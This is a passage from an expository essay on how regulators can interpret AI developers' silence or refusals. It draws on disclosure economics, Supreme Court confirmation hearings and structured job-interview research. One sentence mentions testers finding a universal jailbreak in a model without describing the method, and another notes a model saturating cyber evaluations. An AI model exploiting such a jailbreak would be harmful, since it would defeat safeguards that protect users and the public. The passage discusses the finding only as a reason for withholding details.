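A developer may have a good result and still not want to publish it, because publication would help a competitor or an attacker. Smith's notes include this case too. If publishing costs the developer *c*, measured in the same units as the score, it publishes only if its score minus *c* is at least the estimate it would get by staying silent. With evenly spread scores, that estimate is half the threshold:

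*T* − *c* = *T*/2

*T* = 2*c*

If the cost of publishing is 0.1, developers hide scores below 0.2. If it is 0.3, they hide scores below 0.6, including many above-average ones. If it is 0.5 or more, no developer publishes, so the regulator learns nothing from silence.

Smith suggests that costs are the better explanation when a company clearly has the information, while Dye's model fits better when outsiders can't tell whether it does. Smith mentions research finding that companies often redact the contracts they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Managers on calls with investors also sometimes refuse to give amounts of money, locations or dates, and the researchers thought these managers wanted to protect proprietary information.

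Whether a disclosure hurts a company depends on what competitors would do with it. Smith distinguishes good news that would encourage rivals to produce more, such as evidence of strong demand for a product they also sell, from good news that would discourage them, such as a cost advantage they can't copy. A company has a commercial reason to hide only the first kind. When a developer claims trade secrecy, a questioner can ask what a rival would do differently after seeing the answer. A rival could copy a training method, but would find it harder to exploit the bare fact that a model had failed a safety test. The developer might still lose customers if it published the failure, which is a reason for customers to want to know about it.

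### When the questioner is not sceptical enough

Even when disclosure is free and the evidence certainly exists, unravelling depends on the questioner treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. In their laboratory game, a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then chose an action. If all receivers had been fully sceptical, senders would have gained nothing by withholding information.

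Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to the receivers that senders faced.

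The five-score example shows how such a mistake can persist. Suppose a somewhat sceptical regulator assumes that a silent developer scored 2.5. Developers with scores of 3 or more publish, while those with 1 or 2 stay silent. The silent scores average 1.5, so the regulator overestimates them by one point on average. It won't discover this unless it later sees the withheld scores.

A regulator of AI developers may get little of the feedback that helped Jin and colleagues' receivers, because few companies release the most capable models and a withheld test result may never become public. The regulator could create some feedback by requiring developers to hand over withheld results a year after a model's release and comparing them with its earlier estimates. The public may also need help interpreting companies' silence, and a column on VoxEU argued that policymakers should give customers that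 help.

A questioner can also be too sceptical. When developers have results only half the time, 71% of them stay silent, and most of those have no results to hide. The silent developers' average score is 0.41, so a regulator that gave them all 0 would be further from the truth than one that ignored unravelling and gave them all 0.5.

### Good reasons to refuse

Some respondents refuse because answering would be wrong. A judicial nominee who promised to decide a coming case a particular way would be unfair to the losing side, which is entitled to a judge who hasn't already decided. An AI developer may withhold trade secrets or information that is dangerous to publish. The testers who found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, for example, could not have published the method without helping people misuse the model.

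The likelihood ratio measures how much a refusal should count against the respondent. Here it is the share of careful developers who would refuse divided by the share of hasty ones who would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is initially 50% likely to be careful. If 90% of careful developers and 95% of hasty ones would refuse to publish the details of a jailbreak, the ratio is about 0.95, and a refusal lowers that probability to about 49%. If the regulator asks only whether the model passed a particular test, and 10% of careful developers and 60% of hasty ones would refuse to answer, the ratio is one sixth, and a refusal lowers the probability from 50% to about 14%.

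When every respondent can justify refusing to answer, a refusal is weak evidence, even if some respondents are using the justification to hide something. The lack of a clear yes is also weak evidence when no respondent in the group gives one, as happened at the New York hearing.

Answering a question is sometimes a worse sign than refusing to. A judicial nominee who promises a particular ruling may be less impartial than one who declines to, and a developer that publishes instructions for misusing its model is careless with dangerous information. If careful respondents refuse more often, a questioner who penalises refusal will favour careless ones.

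### Getting more from a refusal

If publication is the problem, the developer can show the evidence confidentially to an inspector, who reports a conclusion without the sensitive details. This lowers the cost of disclosure. In the earlier example, a cost of 0.3 led developers to hide every score below 0.6. If showing the result to an inspector costs 0.05, they hide only scores below 0.1.

Confidential inspection works only if the inspector can report unfavourable findings. A developer that can veto reports will approve the favourable ones and block the rest, so the regulator will still have to guess what a missing report means. The inspector should at least be free to say that a developer refused access, or that it provided a different version of the model from the one it released. The regulator must also be able to trust the inspector, because it can't check the evidence itself, and an inspector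 may have a reason to be lenient if the developer chose and paid them.

To counter selective reporting, the questioner can write a fixed list of items before anyone knows the results. For each item, every developer must give the result, say that it didn't run the test, or say that it is withholding the result. The regulator can then see which scores are missing and whether other developers supplied them. If nine developers give a score and the tenth cites trade secrecy, the tenth should have to explain why its case is different.

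Lists also have drawbacks. Developers may prepare their models for the listed tests at the expense of other risks, and tests can become too easy, as Anthropic found when Claude Opus 4.6 saturated its cyber evaluations. The questioner can keep part of the list secret until the model is finished and regularly replace old tests. Making the list compulsory doesn't guarantee full answers. A later model by Dye (2013) assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of obeying even a legal duty to disclose.

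Asking why a respondent refused takes less effort than either of these. The questioner may first have to establish that the respondent is refusing, because many replies are non-answers, which neither answer the question nor openly refuse to. For example, a company's witness who is asked for a test score might describe how much the company invests in safety. The questioner can then ask, "Are you declining to give the score?" and, if the witness says yes, ask why.

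A specific reason for refusing usually has implications that the questioner can check, which helps because a developer hiding a bad result will give whichever reason sounds best. If a developer says that publishing a score would create a security risk, the questioner can find out whether it published the same score for its previous model. The questioner can also suggest a way around the stated problem, such as showing the score to an inspector with a security clearance. A developer concerned only about security would have little reason to decline.

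Suppose that 90% of careful developers and 30% of hasty ones would accept that offer after refusing to publish. Accepting raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 75%, and declining lowers it to 12.5%. The response to the offer is therefore useful evidence even before the inspector has seen the score, although the regulator may have learned almost nothing from the original refusal.

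## Choosing the questions: evidence from Supreme Court nominees

Since 1955 the Senate Judiciary Committee has routinely questioned Supreme Court nominees in public before the Senate votes on them. Confirmed nominees then leave a public record of votes and written opinions, often for decades. Researchers can therefore compare nominees' answers with a much larger record of later conduct than they have for any AI developer.

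### Answers compared with votes

*An Empirical Analysis of the Confirmation Hearings of the Justices* (Czarnezki, Ford and Ringhand, 2007) made this comparison for the nine justices who sat together under Chief Justice William Rehnquist from 1994 to 2005. The court's membership didn't change for eleven terms, so having served in different periods can't explain differences between the justices' votes.

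The study covered four subjects:

- precedent, or how far the court should follow its own earlier decisions (lawyers call this *stare decisis*);
- originalism, the view that the Constitution should keep the meaning it had when adopted;
- legislative history, meaning the use of records of how Congress drafted and debated a law to interpret it;
- the rights of criminal defendants.

Czarnezki and his co-authors used blind surveys to rank the nominees' statements, then checked whether the rankings matched the justices' voting patterns. They compared what each nominee had said about legislative history with how often that justice's opinions relied on it.

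*No Hints, No Forecasts, No Previews* (Farganis and Wedeking, 2011) summarises the study as finding that nominees' answers do not reliably indicate how they will vote. However, Ringhand told National Public Radio that more specific questions drew more predictive answers, according to ABA Journal's *Are Senators Too Soft on Would-Be Justices?* Nominees gave similar answers about originalism regardless of what they later did. Their answers about defendants' rights were closer to their later votes, though still not very predictive. Clarence Thomas gave the impression at his hearing that he would adhere to precedent, but he then voted to overturn precedents more often than any other justice.

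If nine people give nearly the same answer, any ranking of them depends on small differences in wording. A general question about originalism has the same weakness as "Will you put safety first?" A nominee can agree that the Constitution's original meaning matters without saying what that implies for any particular case.

Nine is a very small sample, though. Suppose a survey ranks nine hypothetical nominees by how strongly they spoke in favour of precedent. Eight later vote in the order their answers suggested, but the one who spoke most strongly votes to follow precedent least often. That exception lowers the rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, from a perfect 1 to 0.4. With nine people, a correlation must be about 0.7 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. A study of this size could easily miss a moderately strong relationship, and a single justice like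 Thomas could make a fairly good question look useless.

The comparison is also uneven in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. John Paul Stevens joined the court in 1975, so the votes counted for him began 19 years after his hearing, while Stephen Breyer's began almost immediately. Senators' questions varied between nominees. Czarnezki and colleagues note that questions about abortion were more prominent in the later hearings, and that questions about legislative intent rose sharply after Antonin Scalia's confirmation in 1986. The study could include only nominees the Senate had confirmed, so if senators rejected someone because of his answers, there are no Supreme Court votes to compare them with.

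### Candour is not honesty

Critics have long complained that Supreme Court nominees don't answer questions, which would leave no answers to compare with their later conduct. Elena Kagan, then a law professor, called the hearings "a vapid and hollow charade" in 1995. To test this complaint, Farganis and Wedeking coded all 10,883 exchanges in the hearings of 30 nominees, from John M. Harlan in 1955 to Kagan in 2010.

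They first separated questions of fact ("Where did you go to law school?") from questions of view ("Do you think the Constitution protects the right to privacy?"). They then put each response into one of five categories.

| Category | What the nominee did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully forthcoming | Answered without qualification or evasion | Sonia Sotomayor said there is a constitutional right to privacy and where the court had found it |
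| Qualified | Gave a reason for not answering fully, then answered in part | Warren Burger saw merit in age limits for chief judges but would not pick an age |
| Not forthcoming | Chose not to answer | Thurgood Marshall would not say whether he disagreed with an opinion, because similar cases were coming to the court |
| Interruption | Had no chance to give even a partial answer | Joe Biden cut in on Scalia |
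| Non-answer | Replied without substance, or gave facts when asked for a view | Asked whether a law on abortion was inconsistent, Sandra Day O'Connor described what the law required |

Two coders checked their consistency on about a tenth of the exchanges. In the larger, later part of that check, they agreed on the candour category 94% of the time.

Most nominees since the 1980s fully answered 60% to 70% of their questions. The rate fell by about 20 percentage points between Robert Bork in 1987 and Kagan in 2010, but it had also fallen during earlier periods. Harlan avoided a question on civil rights almost as soon as his hearing began. Nominees generally did not answer senators from the president's party more fully than senators from the other party.

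Farganis and Wedeking attribute the recent decline mainly to senators asking more about nominees' views, which nominees are less willing to discuss than facts. Suppose a nominee fully answers 90% of factual questions and 60% of questions about views. If half the questions are about views, the nominee fully answers 75% overall. If four fifths are about views, the figure drops to 66%, although the nominee is no more evasive on either kind.

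Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Candour about views declined from David Souter's hearing in 1990 onwards, which would not have happened if only the mix of questions had changed. On civil rights and liberties, the share of fully forthcoming answers fell from 85% for Anthony Kennedy, who followed Bork, to 40% for Sotomayor in 2009. On how judges should decide cases, the share stayed at around 80%. Some of the civil liberties questions may have become harder, since the category ranges from press freedom to abortion, but nominees also seem to have become more guarded on the questions senators most wanted answered.

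Farganis and Wedeking say that their candour scores measure nominees' willingness to answer, not their honesty. A one-word "Absolutely" counts as fully forthcoming even if the nominee believes the opposite, while an honest explanation of why a nominee can't answer lowers the score. They also coded every "I don't know" as not forthcoming, because they couldn't tell whether the nominee really didn't know, though there were only 282 such answers. A questioner who scored respondents this way would learn which answers were worth checking, but would still have to check whether they were true.

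### Bork, Ginsburg and the questions nominees refuse

Bork discussed his views at length in 1987, and the Senate rejected him. Many observers concluded that his candour had lost him the seat and that later nominees learned to say less, although Kennedy, the next nominee, was more forthcoming than Bork, according to Farganis and Wedeking. Whether or not candour lost Bork the seat, the belief that it did gives any later nominee a reason for caution.

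Ruth Bader Ginsburg expressed that caution in 1993, when she said she would offer "no hints, no forecasts, no previews". Under what people now call the Ginsburg rule, a nominee declines to discuss cases before the court or issues likely to come before it. She argued that a judge who forecasts a ruling disregards the details of the case and the duty to decide it impartially. Federal law also requires judges to withdraw from cases in which their impartiality might reasonably be questioned, and some nominees have cited that standard when declining to answer.

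The practice predates Ginsburg. Farganis and Wedeking trace the growing use of this reason to O'Connor's 1981 hearing, the first to be televised. Research by Collins and Ringhand, which SCOTUSblog describes, found that nominees had refused to discuss likely cases long before Ginsburg. But the same nominees, including Ginsburg, were willing to say whether they supported longstanding precedents. Collins and Ringhand found that Neil Gorsuch, in his 2017 hearing, was the least responsive nominee in decades, so the mild decline measured up to 2010 may have steepened since.

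The rule protects a real interest, but it encourages senators to ask less useful questions. Nominees commonly answer general questions about judicial philosophy but hesitate over specific precedents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Questioning Judicial Nominees* (2018). Czarnezki and colleagues found that answers to general questions were the least predictive. A senator who wants nominees to answer will therefore tend to ask the questions least likely to distinguish one from another. Because almost any nominee can invoke the rule, a refusal is weak evidence of how that nominee will vote.

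### What "settled" meant in the testimony on Roe

The dispute over *Roe v. Wade* shows how much can depend on a single word. In that 1973 case, the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion. In 1992 it reaffirmed the core of that decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and in June 2022 it overruled both in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Thomas, Samuel Alito, Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted to overrule, and senators had asked all five about *Roe*.

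At his 2006 hearing, Alito called *Roe* "an important precedent of the Supreme Court". Asked whether it was settled law, he said that it was entitled to respect as a precedent, but he distinguished this from being settled in the sense that the court could not re-examine it.

When a senator asked Gorsuch in 2017 whether the court had decided *Roe* correctly, he replied that it was "a precedent of the United States Supreme Court" and that the court had reaffirmed it. This seems to count as a non-answer in Farganis and Wedeking's scheme, because the senator asked for a view and Gorsuch gave facts. Kavanaugh said in 2018 that *Roe* was "settled as a precedent of the Supreme Court" and stressed that *Casey* had reaffirmed it. Barrett was less reassuring in 2020, saying that the number of questions she was getting about *Roe* suggested it was not a "super-precedent", meaning a case so widely accepted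 that nobody seriously proposes overruling it. In 1991, Thomas had declined to give his view of the case.

None of the five promised to uphold *Roe*. Their defenders point out that the nominees accurately described its legal status. Lower courts had to follow *Roe*, but the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, as it did when it rejected racial segregation in schools in 1954. Alito had explained this distinction in public, and giving the firmer assurance some senators wanted would have meant prejudging a case.

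Critics argue that a statement can be accurate and still mislead. Senators wanted to know what the nominees would do, and the nominees knew that many listeners would take "settled" as reassurance. Susan Collins, a Republican senator who supports abortion rights and had voted for Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, called the *Dobbs* decision "inconsistent" with what the two men had said in their testimony and in meetings with her.

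Her account of one of those meetings is the best evidence for the critics. In a 2018 speech explaining her vote, Collins told the Senate that she had asked Kavanaugh whether five justices believing a long-established precedent was wrong would be enough to overturn it, and that he had "emphatically" said no. That answer came closer to describing future conduct than anything he said about *Roe*'s status. But he could still vote as he did without contradicting it, because the *Dobbs* majority didn't rely only on its view that *Roe* was wrong. It also argued that *Roe* was badly reasoned, that the tests it had led to were unworkable, and that other considerations favoured overruling it. A justice who thinks a precedent is wrong will often find further reasons like these, so Kavanaugh's reported answer ruled out very little.

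The testimony doesn't establish what any of the five privately intended. Barrett's and Alito's answers gave fair warning of their later votes, while Kavanaugh's were more reassuring than his later vote justified. To prove perjury, a prosecutor would have to show that Kavanaugh knowingly said something false, and "settled as a precedent" was true when he said it.

A nominee's use of the word "settled" did little to predict a later vote on *Roe*. Sotomayor had also described the core of *Roe* as "settled" in 2009, and she dissented in *Dobbs*. A floor statement in the Congressional Record (2010) had already included the complaint that nominees frequently broke their assurances about following precedent, with Chief Justice John Roberts and Alito as examples. But in *Dobbs*, Roberts was the only justice appointed by a Republican president who did not vote to overrule *Roe*.

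### Looking at the record instead

When nominees avoid answering, people can turn to other evidence. *Judging Judicial Nominees* (2025) reports two survey experiments and argues that citizens can use a nominee's past legal practice and interest groups' statements to tell whether the nominee shares their views.

Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, measured how well information available before confirmation predicts a justice's votes. They combined two imperfect measures of a nominee's ideology. One was how liberal or conservative the nominee appeared in newspaper editorials. The other was the best available score on a left–right scale that political scientists derive from politicians' votes and announced positions. For former members of Congress, this score came from their own voting records. For most appeals court judges, it was an estimate based on the scores of the president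 and senators involved in their selection, and for most other nominees, it was the score of the president who nominated them.

They then compared the combined score with a score summarizing each justice's votes. The table gives the results for justices nominated from 1958 to 2005. Each figure is the share of the variation in justices' voting scores that the clue accounts for, adjusted for the small number of justices.

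| Clue available before confirmation | First year | First five years | First ten years | Whole career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 87% | 70% | 66% | 53% |
| Newspaper editorials alone | 75% | 56% | 53% | 44% |
| Nominating president's ideology alone | 68% | 44% | 40% | 27% |

(The five-year figure for the combined score is 77% in the article's introduction.)

The bottom row does not depend on the nominee's answers. Editorials might reflect some of what a nominee said before confirmation, but the president's ideology does not, and it alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in first-year votes. A senator could therefore have made a good guess about how a new justice would vote without attending the hearing.

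O'Connor's case shows why combining the clues helped. Editorials made her look like a liberal Republican, with a score of 0.07 on a scale where higher numbers are more conservative. Accounting for her nomination by Ronald Reagan raised the estimate to 0.39. Her first-year votes scored 0.29, closer to the combined estimate.

These figures come from only about 20 justices and describe how well a formula fits votes already cast, which is easier than forecasting the votes of new justices. The same combined score accounted for only 21% of the variation in first-year votes among justices nominated from 1937 to 1957. Cameron and Park suggest that presidents may since have changed how they choose nominees to get more predictable ones. If so, the good results for later justices may depend on presidents continuing to choose that way.

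A general left–right score can also fail badly on a particular issue. For abortion, a simple rule is that Republican appointees vote to overrule *Roe* and Democratic appointees vote to keep it. In *Dobbs* that rule was right for every justice except Roberts. In *Casey*, thirty years earlier, it was right for only three of the nine, because five Republican appointees voted to keep the core of *Roe* and the court's only Democratic appointee voted to overrule it. By 2016 the selection itself had become more informative, because Donald Trump said during a presidential debate that his appointments would lead to *Roe* being overturned "automatically". All three of his appointees voted to overrule it, so his statement about whom he would choose was a better forecast than anything they said about precedent.

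Hearings may still add something. Cameron and Park didn't test whether a nominee's answers would improve a forecast based on the record, and answers can be useful even if they predict less well on their own. In their results for justices nominated from 1958 onwards, the combined score accounted for 71% of the variation in how often justices voted for the liberal side in economic cases and 67% in civil liberties cases. It accounted for only 31% in cases about the division of power between the states and the federal government, and essentially none in tax cases. This suggests that a senator who already has a good idea of how a nominee will vote on civil liberties could learn more by asking about subjects on which the record is a poor guide. Nominees may also have less reason to be evasive about those subjects, since a view on tax law is unlikely to lose them many votes.

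### Why election pledges are different

Politicians seeking office are in a similar position to nominees, but they often keep their promises. Robert Thomson and colleagues, in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and significantly more so than parties that did not. Parties that governed alone had the highest fulfilment rates. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar one.

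An election pledge can commit a party to something anyone can check, such as cutting a named tax. A nominee's statement that "I respect precedent" can't be checked in the same way, because a justice can respect a precedent and still vote to overrule it. Party leaders also face voters again, while a justice with life tenure never needs the Senate's approval to keep the job. Unlike a party, a judge also cannot properly promise a result.

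The difference between governing parties and the rest shows that power over the outcome matters. A party outside government may fail to deliver a sincere pledge because it doesn't control the decision, and a party in a coalition may have to give the pledge up in negotiations. The high rates also reflect more than honesty, since a party can easily keep a promise to do what it was going to do anyway or what officials had already planned. Even so, the study is good evidence that people seeking power don't routinely abandon what they promised to get it, at least when the promise is specific and they have the means to keep it.

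### Asking about cases already decided

A nominee can't properly promise a result, but a senator can still ask about something more specific than judicial philosophy. Robert Post and Reva Siegel, two law professors, proposed in 2006 that senators ask nominees how they would have voted in cases the Supreme Court has already decided. Ringhand made a similar suggestion after her study with Czarnezki and Ford, arguing in the ABA Journal report that such answers would give the public the same kind of information it already has about sitting justices, who have published their opinions on decided cases. Having written an opinion in one abortion case does not disqualify a justice from hearing the next.

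The main objection to asking nominees about decided cases is that the same issue can return to the court. A nominee who has told the Senate that a case was wrongly decided may then feel bound to say so again as a justice. The person who loses the later case might reasonably wonder whether the justice committed to that vote partly to get confirmed. A sitting justice's earlier opinion doesn't raise this doubt, because the justice formed it after reading the arguments in a real dispute and wasn't trying to win a senator's vote.

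However, the objection can be extended to exclude almost every case. Rehnquist and Scalia both declined to discuss *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision that established the court's power to strike down laws, saying that some of its issues might arise again. Farganis and Wedeking describe this as the practical difficulty with the proposal, since a nominee can call nearly anything unsettled. Some scholars would accept this limit. Stephen Carter, for example, argued that senators should confine themselves to a nominee's qualifications and capacity for moral reflection.

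A senator can reduce both problems by asking for reasoning instead of a verdict. For example, the senator might ask which of two published opinions in a past case the nominee found more persuasive, and what fact would have changed the nominee's answer. Such a question leaves the nominee free to decide a later case differently, but is harder to answer with a stock phrase.

Almost any nominee will praise the 1954 decision against segregated schools, so asking about it can only identify one who won't. Asking about a case decided five to four is more useful, because respected judges took each side and the nominee can defend either answer. If senators asked every nominee about the same few divided cases, they could compare the answers directly.

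## Structuring and scoring the interview: evidence from job applicants

Employers have far more data than the Senate on whether answers predict conduct. They question many applicants for similar jobs, hire some of them and then routinely rate their work. Researchers use these ratings to calculate the interview's predictive validity, the correlation between its scores and later measured conduct. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

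### What a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 means

Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of the applicants would do the job well. An employer that hired at random would expect 50 good performers. The table shows how many it could expect if it hired the 100 applicants with the highest interview scores, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between score and performance | Good performers among the 100 hired | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants performs better |
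|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 61 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 73 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 67% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the employer gets 23 more good performers among its 100 hires than it would by chance, which is well worth the cost of an interview. But 27 of the hires still perform badly, and if the employer chose between two random applicants by score, it would pick the worse one more than a third of the time. A score in the top fifth is about 2.7 times as common among good performers as among poor ones when the correlation is 0.4, and about 1.6 times as common when it is 0.2.

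### Why the standard figures fell

For more than twenty years, the standard figures for how well selection methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that these methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

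| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Level exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured interview (interviewer's discretion) | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Work sample (the applicant does part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test (a questionnaire about honesty and rule-breaking) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
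| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Much of the change comes from an adjustment for range restriction. An employer can compare scores with performance only for the people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers therefore adjust the observed correlation upwards.

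The adjustment for range restriction makes sense if the employer used the scores to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers gave the interview or test to employees whom the employer had hired in some other way. These employees' scores are bunched only to the extent that the old method favoured the same people as the new one. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the two methods correlate at 0.5 or less, and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the spread of scores shrinks by no more than about 10%. Earlier researchers had estimated the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. For structured interviews, they raised the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.37 to allow for errors in the performance ratings, and then to 0.51 for range restriction, using an adjustment taken from 14 of 245 studies.

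Newer data also lowered some figures. Removing the range adjustment lowers the figure for unstructured interviews from 0.38 to 0.27, and adding a larger and more recent set of studies lowers it to 0.19. The new figure for work samples comes from a different collection of 54 studies, 53 of which tested existing employees.

The figure for integrity tests, 0.31, is the least secure. It is the average of estimates from two analyses of job applicants, 0.44 and 0.18, each covering about 7,000 people. Two researchers tried to reconcile the estimates and failed. The higher one draws on unpublished data, some of it from test publishers, that outsiders cannot re-examine. An employer that treats 0.31 as settled could be overestimating or underestimating the tests by a wide margin.

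Defenders of the older method have objected to the re-analysis. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions under which range restriction would matter even among existing employees. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, complained that the case against the adjustments was conceptual and that such an important challenge needed empirical evidence. Sackett and his co-authors replied in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that their position follows from the standard formulas. They accept that restriction can be large, but only if the old and new selection methods correlate above 0.7 and the employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer, which they consider implausible for the average study.

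The formulas show how much restriction a particular hiring history would produce, but most studies don't report that history, so neither side can prove which adjustment is right. The choice between types of interview doesn't depend on which one is. When Sackett and colleagues applied the largest adjustments they considered plausible, the estimates rose to 0.48 for structured interviews and only 0.22 for unstructured ones.

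A follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cites an analysis of 113 studies from this century that gives an even lower figure for mental ability tests, 0.23. It also points out that the best predictors tend to be specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, rather than measures of general traits.

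All these figures depend on how employers measure performance. *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023) notes that the measure is usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee typically correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6, and researchers raise the correlations between interview scores and job performance to allow for this. Without any adjustments, the average correlations are 0.32 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones. A supervisor may also like an employee for the same reasons the interviewer did, in which case the interview partly predicts the supervisor's opinion instead of the employee's conduct.

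### What each part of the structure does

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and independent raters score each answer on a scale written in advance. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) examined 15 possible features of structure and found that interviews in published research typically had about six. It is still unclear how many an interviewer needs.

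When all applicants get the same questions, differences in their scores can't come from some having had easier ones. The interviewer also has less freedom to pursue a first impression. Even small talk can matter. In one study that Levashina and her co-authors review, impressions formed before the first real question were related to later ratings and job offers.

An anchored rating scale describes what an answer must contain to earn each score. For a question about finding a mistake late in a project, the top score might require that the applicant reported it the same day and explained what it would cost to fix. The middle score might go to someone who reported it only after delivery, and the lowest to someone who kept quiet. Without these descriptions, two raters may give the same answer different scores, and a fluent speaker may score well without saying much. Across 19 studies of questions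 about past behavior, interviews with anchored scales had an average correlation with performance of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for those without. Employers that used anchored scales may have been more careful in other ways too, so the scales may not account for the whole difference.

Independent raters help because their individual errors partly cancel out. If each rater's scores correlate with performance at *r*, and any two raters' scores correlate with each other at *a*, the average score of *k* raters correlates with performance at:

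*r* × √(*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *a*])

If *r* is 0.30 and *a* is 0.50, the average of two raters' scores correlates at about 0.35, and the average of four at about 0.38. If the raters confer first and all write down the same score, *a* is 1 and the average of four scores is no better than a single score.

The formula also shows that extra raters add little when raters already agree closely. In structured interviews, agreement between raters is 0.76 to 0.79, so a second rater improves the correlation by only about 6%. An organisation that can't afford a panel could get much of the benefit from a good rating scale.

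### Hypothetical questions and questions about the past

A situational question asks what the applicant would do in an imagined case, on the assumption that intentions predict behavior. The original versions posed a dilemma so that the right answer wouldn't be obvious. One asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and caring for ill relatives. A past-behavior question asks what the applicant did in a real case ("Tell me about a time when…"), on the assumption that people tend to act as they have before.

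Levashina and colleagues report two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that compared the two types. The figures are unadjusted correlations with job performance.

| Meta-analysis | Situational | Past-behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Small (2002) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues (2004) | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Past-behavior questions have a small advantage on average, but researchers disagree about how general it is. In the 2004 analysis, situational questions did worse for complex jobs (0.18) than for simple ones (0.27), while past-behavior questions did about equally well for both. Individual studies conflict. In one, situational questions predicted how well people in complex jobs worked in teams better than past-behavior questions did (0.41 against 0.34). In another, past-behavior questions predicted performance in complex jobs (0.32), while the result for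 situational questions (0.09) was indistinguishable from chance. In both studies, the weaker type of question added no predictive value beyond the stronger one.

Situational and past-behavior questions don't seem to measure the same thing. Huffcutt, Weyhrauch and Culbertson (2017), in *A tale of two formats*, combined 29 results from 8,148 people and found a correlation of only 0.40 between the two types when they were written to assess the same attributes. Most of the research reviewed by Levashina et al. suggests that situational questions measure whether applicants know what they ought to do, more than what they intend to do. Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues say situational interviews are among the best predictors, but that why they work is still unclear.

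Hypothetical questions reveal less when the questioner already expects the respondent to know the right answer. An applicant for a first job as a supervisor may not know how to handle a complaint, so a hypothetical question can separate those who do from those who don't. A large AI company's policy director knows what a regulator wants to hear about a failed safety test. Asking instead when a test result last delayed a release, and by how long, requires the director to name an event that others can check.

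Questions about the past have weaknesses too, because some respondents have no relevant experience and others remember it badly. *Structured interviews* (2023) recommends taking the respondent through the event in small steps, as lawyers do with eyewitnesses, instead of asking for the whole story at once. Many researchers recommend using both types of question, since each may capture something the other misses.

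### How much applicants fake

Almost all applicants try to manage the impression they make, even in structured interviews. Much of this is honest, as when an engineer emphasizes a project that went well. Faking means inventing achievements, exaggerating real ones or hiding relevant failures. In a study of undergraduates applying for jobs, a majority admitted to some faking, although the definition included slight embellishment. They faked less in more structured interviews, and more on situational questions than on questions about past behavior.

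Follow-up questions can increase faking. The researchers in that study expected probing for detail to discourage invention, but applicants faked more when interviewers probed. Some said afterwards that they took the probes as hints about which answers mattered. Levashina and colleagues recommend planned, neutral follow-ups for every applicant. They also predict that asking who can verify a claim will reduce faking, but they leave this for others to test.

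Evidence on how far faking lowers validity is indirect. Correlations are about 0.10 lower in studies of real applicants than in studies of existing employees, for both types of question. Applicants have more reason to fake, but part of the gap may arise because employees can draw on their current job when answering. In an experiment on interviews designed to assess personality, interviewers' ratings correlated with students' descriptions of themselves on several traits when the students answered honestly, but none of the correlations was statistically significant when the students answered as if applying for a job. The same research team found that people faked less in interviews than on personality questionnaires.

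Both of the conflicting analyses of integrity tests used scores from job applicants, so their estimates of 0.44 and 0.18 already reflect any faking, which seems especially easy on a test that asks dishonest people about their dishonesty. Faking evidently didn't make the tests useless, but the estimates are too far apart to show how much it reduced their predictive value.

Faking can also seriously damage hiring decisions even when scores still correlate fairly well with performance. Suppose 100 applicants' honest scores would correlate with performance at 0.40, but ten of them, all average performers, fake a score that only about 2% of honest applicants reach. The correlation across all 100 falls only to about 0.32, but if the employer hires the ten highest scorers, about eight of them will be fakers. If everyone had exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't have changed and the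 employer would have hired the same people as if everyone had been honest.

### What carries over to AI developers

As with job applicants, a questioner can ask every AI developer the same questions, write the scoring scale before hearing any answers and have raters score separately. These procedures remove errors that would arise in any interview. Companies will probably learn the questions in advance, but this may not matter much. Applicants who knew what the interviewer was assessing got higher scores, but in one study, giving applicants the questions beforehand did not make the interview less predictive.

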